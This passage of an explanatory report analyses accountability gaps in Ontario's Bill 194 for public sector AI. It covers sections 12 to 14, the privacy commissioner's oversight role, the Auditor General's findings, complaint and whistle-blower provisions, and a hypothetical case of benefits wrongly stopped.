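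Global News reported that the commissioners called their guidance "urgent and pressing" because the government was still working on its AI regulations. In *Ontario's Information & Privacy and Human Rights Commissioners issue joint Principles*, Scassa agreed that the guidance fills a gap left by the province's delay, and saw "no obvious movement" on the regulations. She noted that the IPC had already looked into remote exam proctoring, AI note-taking tools and campus vending machines with face detection. On its page *Using AI to better serve people in Ontario*, the government promises only further consultation on "potential requirements" for the broader public sector.

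### Access to records after Bill 97

Freedom of information requests are another way to find out about public sector AI, and in 2026 Ontario restricted them. Bill 97, a budget bill, passed on 23 April without committee hearings and received royal assent the next day. It removed the records of the premier, cabinet ministers, parliamentary assistants and their offices from FIPPA (Burns, 2026, *Ontario FOI changes 'one of the most serious attacks on the public's right to know'*). FIPPA's privacy safeguards therefore no longer apply to those records either, according to JURIST's *Ontario passes law shielding provincial ministers' records from information requests* (2026).

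The change is not specific to AI, and Refdesk's *Ontario's Bill 97 FOI Clampdown Just Passed* (2026) advises people making requests that records held by the permanent public service remain accessible. Someone can still ask a ministry for its risk assessment of a benefits system or its contract with the supplier, subject to FIPPA's usual exemptions. But if cabinet used section 7 to exempt a public body from disclosure, people could no longer use a request to obtain a minister's emails about the reasons.

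Freedom of information requests may also take longer. In September the government paused all requests for more than a week, according to Global News' *Inside the Ford government's pause on all freedom of information requests* (2026). Bill 97 also gave institutions more time to respond under the provincial and municipal access laws, according to WeirFoulds' *Bill 97 Explained* (2026). The delay matters most for hospitals and municipalities because the directive does not require them to publish a list of their AI systems, so a request may be the only way to find out what they use.

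## Who answers when an automated decision goes wrong?

The Act makes no one answerable to the person a decision affects. It has no fines, inspectors or complaints process for AI, and three sections limit what someone could do about a breach. Cabinet has made no AI regulation, so there is nothing to breach yet. If it makes one, those three sections will still apply, since cabinet cannot change them by regulation.

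### Sections 12, 13 and 14

Under section 12 of the Government of Ontario's consolidated text, nothing in the Act or its regulations "establishes a private law duty of care owing to any person". A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm someone, and anyone who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed them one. Section 12 stops people from using the Act to show this, but it does not remove duties that exist for other reasons. A hospital already owes its patients a duty of care, so a patient could still sue if staff harmed them by relying on a faulty triage tool. Someone who wrongly lost a benefit would probably have a harder time, because courts are more reluctant to find that a government owes a duty of care to the people it pays or regulates.

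Under section 13, a public body's failure to comply with the Act does not affect the validity of its decisions. If a regulation required a person to review every refusal of a licence and an agency skipped the reviews, the refusals would stand unless the applicants could show some other legal flaw. There is a practical case for such a section, since a late report could otherwise put thousands of decisions in doubt. But section 13 treats a late report and a missing human review alike. McCarthy did not discuss the section in his testimony.

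In their brief for the Dais, Tessono and colleagues argued that section 13, together with section 14, which lets other laws prevail in a conflict, gave public bodies significant room not to comply. They recommended removing or changing both sections. Their case against section 13 was stronger. Deleting section 14 could have hurt the people the Dais wanted to protect, because the section keeps a weak AI regulation from overriding FIPPA.

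### The Clearview AI example

André Côté of the Dais asked the committee what would stop a ministry, a municipality or "a rogue university like mine" from ignoring the Act, according to the Legislative Assembly of Ontario's transcript for 14 November. No member took up the question. The province has informal leverage, because it funds hospitals and universities and ministers can give orders to their own ministries, but someone in government would have to notice the breach and want to act on it.

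Côté's example was police use of Clearview AI, a facial recognition service built on images of faces scraped from the internet. He said police had used it without governance or internal controls and in violation of privacy law. The Dais's brief names the force as the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The federal privacy commissioner investigated and found serious, systemic gaps in how the RCMP tracked and assessed new ways of collecting personal information.

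The RCMP example does not fit Bill 194 very well. The RCMP is a federal force, so the Act could not have bound it even with strong penalties, and privacy law already covered what the police were doing. The case better supports the Dais's other proposal, an independent regulator with enough powers and technical staff to oversee the Act, because it took an outside investigation to establish what had gone wrong inside the RCMP.

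### Who checks that public bodies comply?

McCarthy told the committee that the legislative framework included provisions for the privacy commissioner "to provide oversight and guidance on the implementation of the regulations". He added that he would be accountable to the legislature as the minister responsible. About an hour later Kosseim testified that Schedule 1, which contains the AI sections, "makes no reference to my office at all".

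Kosseim was right about Schedule 1, and the enacted version still does not mention her office. The bill's preamble mentions the value of independent oversight, but none of its sections provides for it. McCarthy's description fits Schedule 2 much better. According to the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, that schedule requires provincial institutions to assess privacy risks before collecting personal information and to report serious breaches to the commissioner. It also lets her review their information practices and order changes. These powers come from FIPPA and enforce FIPPA's rules. If McCarthy meant that she would also oversee regulations made under the Act, as he seemed to, he was mistaken.

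Her existing powers would still cover some AI problems, such as a ministry feeding personal information into a system without legal authority, but not others. If a regulation required hospitals to adopt an AI accountability framework, a hospital that didn't would break the Act without necessarily breaking any privacy law.

McCarthy's second point is true but incomplete. Ministers answer to the legislature, where opposition members can question them. But members first have to learn that something has gone wrong, and the Act does not require anyone to report to them on AI. The IPC called the arrangement a "self-governing model" because the government would oversee public bodies' compliance with its own rules.

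The IPC's draft amendment was more modest than this criticism suggests. It would have confirmed that the commissioner kept the powers she already had under Ontario's privacy laws over the bodies the Act covers. It would not clearly have let her enforce the hospital's duty to adopt a framework. The regulator the Dais proposed could have enforced that duty, but the Act includes neither proposal.

### Bouma's objection

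Will Bouma said the morning's testimony gave him the impression that critics wanted to move oversight from an elected minister to an "unelected bureaucracy". He said he rejected "the notion of a large administrative state". He was questioning Roxana Sultan of the Vector Institute, who said she was not qualified to say where the responsibility should lie. But she had warned in her opening statement that the commissioner's new powers under Schedule 2 might discourage hospitals from sharing anonymised health data for AI research.

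Kristyn Wong-Tam replied that the legislature already had independent officers who oversaw public spending, members' conduct and public services. A stronger answer is that making rules and checking compliance are separate jobs. Under the IPC's proposals, cabinet would still have made the AI regulations, and the commissioner, an officer of the legislature, would have checked compliance in areas that affected privacy. The minister is badly placed to check compliance alone, because his own ministry is one of the bodies to be checked. Bouma seemed to accept the principle that morning, when he asked McCarthy how stronger investigative powers for the commissioner would make the government more accountable.

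His objection is stronger against a broader proposal in the IPC's submission that an independent body be able to enforce all six of the IPC's AI principles. One principle would have required systems to support economic security and the environment. Whether a benefits system does that is partly a political question, and it is reasonable to want an elected person to decide it.

### What the Auditor General found

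*Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government*, a May 2026 report by the independent Office of the Auditor General of Ontario, assessed the province's AI strategy and how the government approved and monitored AI use by its staff. According to CP24 (2026), the audit ran from January to November 2025, the strategy still lacked several "key components", and thousands of civil servants were using unsafe AI websites.

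Auditor General Shelley Spence found that the ministry in charge of public service AI lacked "consistently effective processes and procedures" for managing it, as quoted in HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. The ministry, formerly McCarthy's, had sponsored Bill 194. Ministries were already subject to the province's separate AI directive throughout the audit period, so a lack of rules cannot fully explain these shortcomings.

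The audit also found that AI note-taking systems used by doctors had invented information, recorded prescriptions wrongly and missed important details about patients' mental health. Even with a full set of regulations, the Act would be of limited use against such errors. Cabinet could apply it to hospitals, but generally not to family doctors in private practice, because they are not usually public sector entities.

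The audit supports Wong-Tam's reply to Bouma. Spence is unelected, and her report took no decisions away from the minister. It gave elected members the information they needed to question the government. But an auditor can only recommend changes, and her office does not reopen individual cases.

### The right to complain

Schedule 2 gave people an explicit right under FIPPA to bring privacy complaints to the commissioner, which the IPC called long overdue. As tabled, however, the bill seemed to give that right only to people whom an institution had notified of a privacy breach. Kosseim told the committee that the provision was "one of the most narrow clauses that I have seen". Someone who found out on her own that an employee had been snooping in her file could not complain, and neither could someone who thought a ministry was using inaccurate information about him. The gap for inaccurate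 information matters more for AI, because a system can reach a bad decision from inaccurate data without any breach for the institution to report.

Kosseim wanted anyone to be able to complain if they had reasonable grounds to believe that an institution had broken FIPPA's privacy rules. Ontario's privacy laws for health care and children's services already allow such complaints. When a government member asked for her most important recommendations, she named this right to complain and independent oversight of AI.

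The legislature passed the bill almost unchanged, so it does not appear to have widened the clause. According to Singh, Kosseim wrote after the vote that people still had "no clear or direct avenue" to complain about inaccurate personal information and the decisions based on it, including those made through AI.

Her criticism needs one qualification, because the clause on reviews, as it appears in her office's submission, also lets the commissioner investigate when she has "other reason to believe" that an institution is breaking the rules. A letter from someone with no formal right to complain could therefore still lead to a review.

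The new right also applies only to provincial institutions. Bill 194 did not amend the municipal privacy law, which covers cities, public libraries and most school boards. The IPC said in June 2024 that institutions covered by that law accounted for two-thirds of the privacy breaches and complaints reported to it in each of the previous two years.

Suppliers also complicate accountability. The bill let the commissioner demand records from an institution, but the IPC also wanted the power to examine other people under oath, including contractors that process data. An IBM Canada executive, Tiéoulé Traoré, told the committee that the organisations deploying AI were best placed to assess the risks of a specific use, according to the Legislative Assembly of Ontario's transcript for 15 November. This division of responsibility suits IBM, which sells AI, but the Act works in roughly the same way,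 placing the duties on the public body even if a third party built the system. That makes it clear who is responsible, but a city that bought a product may not be able to explain why the product flagged a particular resident.

### Whistle-blowers

Employees are often the first to see that a system is making mistakes. McCarthy listed whistle-blower protection among the bill's features, and Schedule 2 allows anyone with reasonable grounds to report a breach of FIPPA to the commissioner and ask her to keep their name confidential. The IPC objected that an employer can often work out who made the report and that the bill did not forbid retaliation, which the health and children's services privacy laws prohibit.

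The FIPPA clause also does not cover breaches of the Act. The IPC drafted a clause for Schedule 1 that would have let people report those breaches to the commissioner or to an officer chosen by the minister. It would have banned employers from dismissing, demoting or harassing people for reporting, with fines of up to $5,000. The enacted Schedule 1 contains no whistle-blower clause. If cabinet brought cities under section 5 and a city analyst reported that a system did not comply with the regulation, nothing in the Act would protect her job.

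### A hypothetical benefits case

Suppose an Ontario ministry uses an AI system to look for disability benefit recipients with undeclared income. The system confuses a woman's file with that of someone with a similar name. A caseworker accepts the result and stops her payments.

The Act currently gives her nothing because no regulation has brought the ministry under section 5 or 6. The separate directive only requires the ministry to tell her that AI was involved and give her a way to ask about it.

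Future regulations under Ontario's statute could do more. Under section 7, cabinet could require the ministry to keep records of the system's performance and to tell the recipient how to make inquiries about the system. Cabinet could also make the human oversight duty in section 6 specific by requiring a caseworker to check the original documents before stopping anyone's payments. That rule would probably have prevented the mistake if staff had followed it. If they hadn't, under section 13 the breach alone would not invalidate the decision, and section 12 would prevent her from basing a negligence claim on the Act. The records might still help her challenge the decision under other laws.

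Her best route is probably an appeal. Under the Ontario Disability Support Program Act, 1997, she can ask for an internal review and then appeal to the Social Benefits Tribunal, which can overturn the decision. She would have to prove only that she did not have the income, not anything about the AI system.

Judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully and fairly, matters more for benefits that have no appeal tribunal. Ontario's Judicial Review Procedure Act normally gives people 30 days to apply. In *Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a reasonable decision must be justified, transparent and intelligible, so a ministry whose only reason was an unexplained match would struggle to defend its decision. Section 13 would not block such a challenge, because the applicant would rely on general administrative law. The court would usually send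 the case back for a new decision instead of awarding the benefit itself.

A human rights application would help only if the mistake involved discrimination, for example if the system confused names from one ethnic group more often than names from others. The Human Rights Tribunal of Ontario can award compensation, but she would need evidence of the pattern within the one-year time limit. She is unlikely to find that evidence in her own file.

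A privacy complaint could rely on FIPPA's requirement that institutions take reasonable steps to ensure that the personal information they use is accurate. But if the ministry never notified her of a privacy breach, the clause that the IPC criticised would not give her a right to complain. She could still write to the commissioner and hope for a review. Even a successful review would not restore her payments, because the orders listed in the IPC's submission concern how an institution handles information. The commissioner could order the ministry to change its matching process, but that would mainly help people whose information is matched later.

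Charles Finlay, who heads a cyber security centre at Toronto Metropolitan University, told the committee that the Charter, the Human Rights Code and other statutes were already "a sufficient guardrail" for the regulations. This example partly supports him, because the woman has a real chance of getting her benefits back without the Act. Susie Lindsay of the Law Commission of Ontario replied that human rights law was an "ex post assessment", meaning it applies after the harm. She added that places with similar human rights laws, including the Netherlands and Australia, had still deployed discriminatory systems.

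Her point about timing also applies to the appeal and to judicial review. Christopher Parsons of the IPC had warned the day before that losing benefits can have devastating consequences for vulnerable people, who may not be able to recover. FIPPA's accuracy rule does apply before a decision, but it is general and does not specifically require a caseworker to check an AI system's match before stopping someone's payments.
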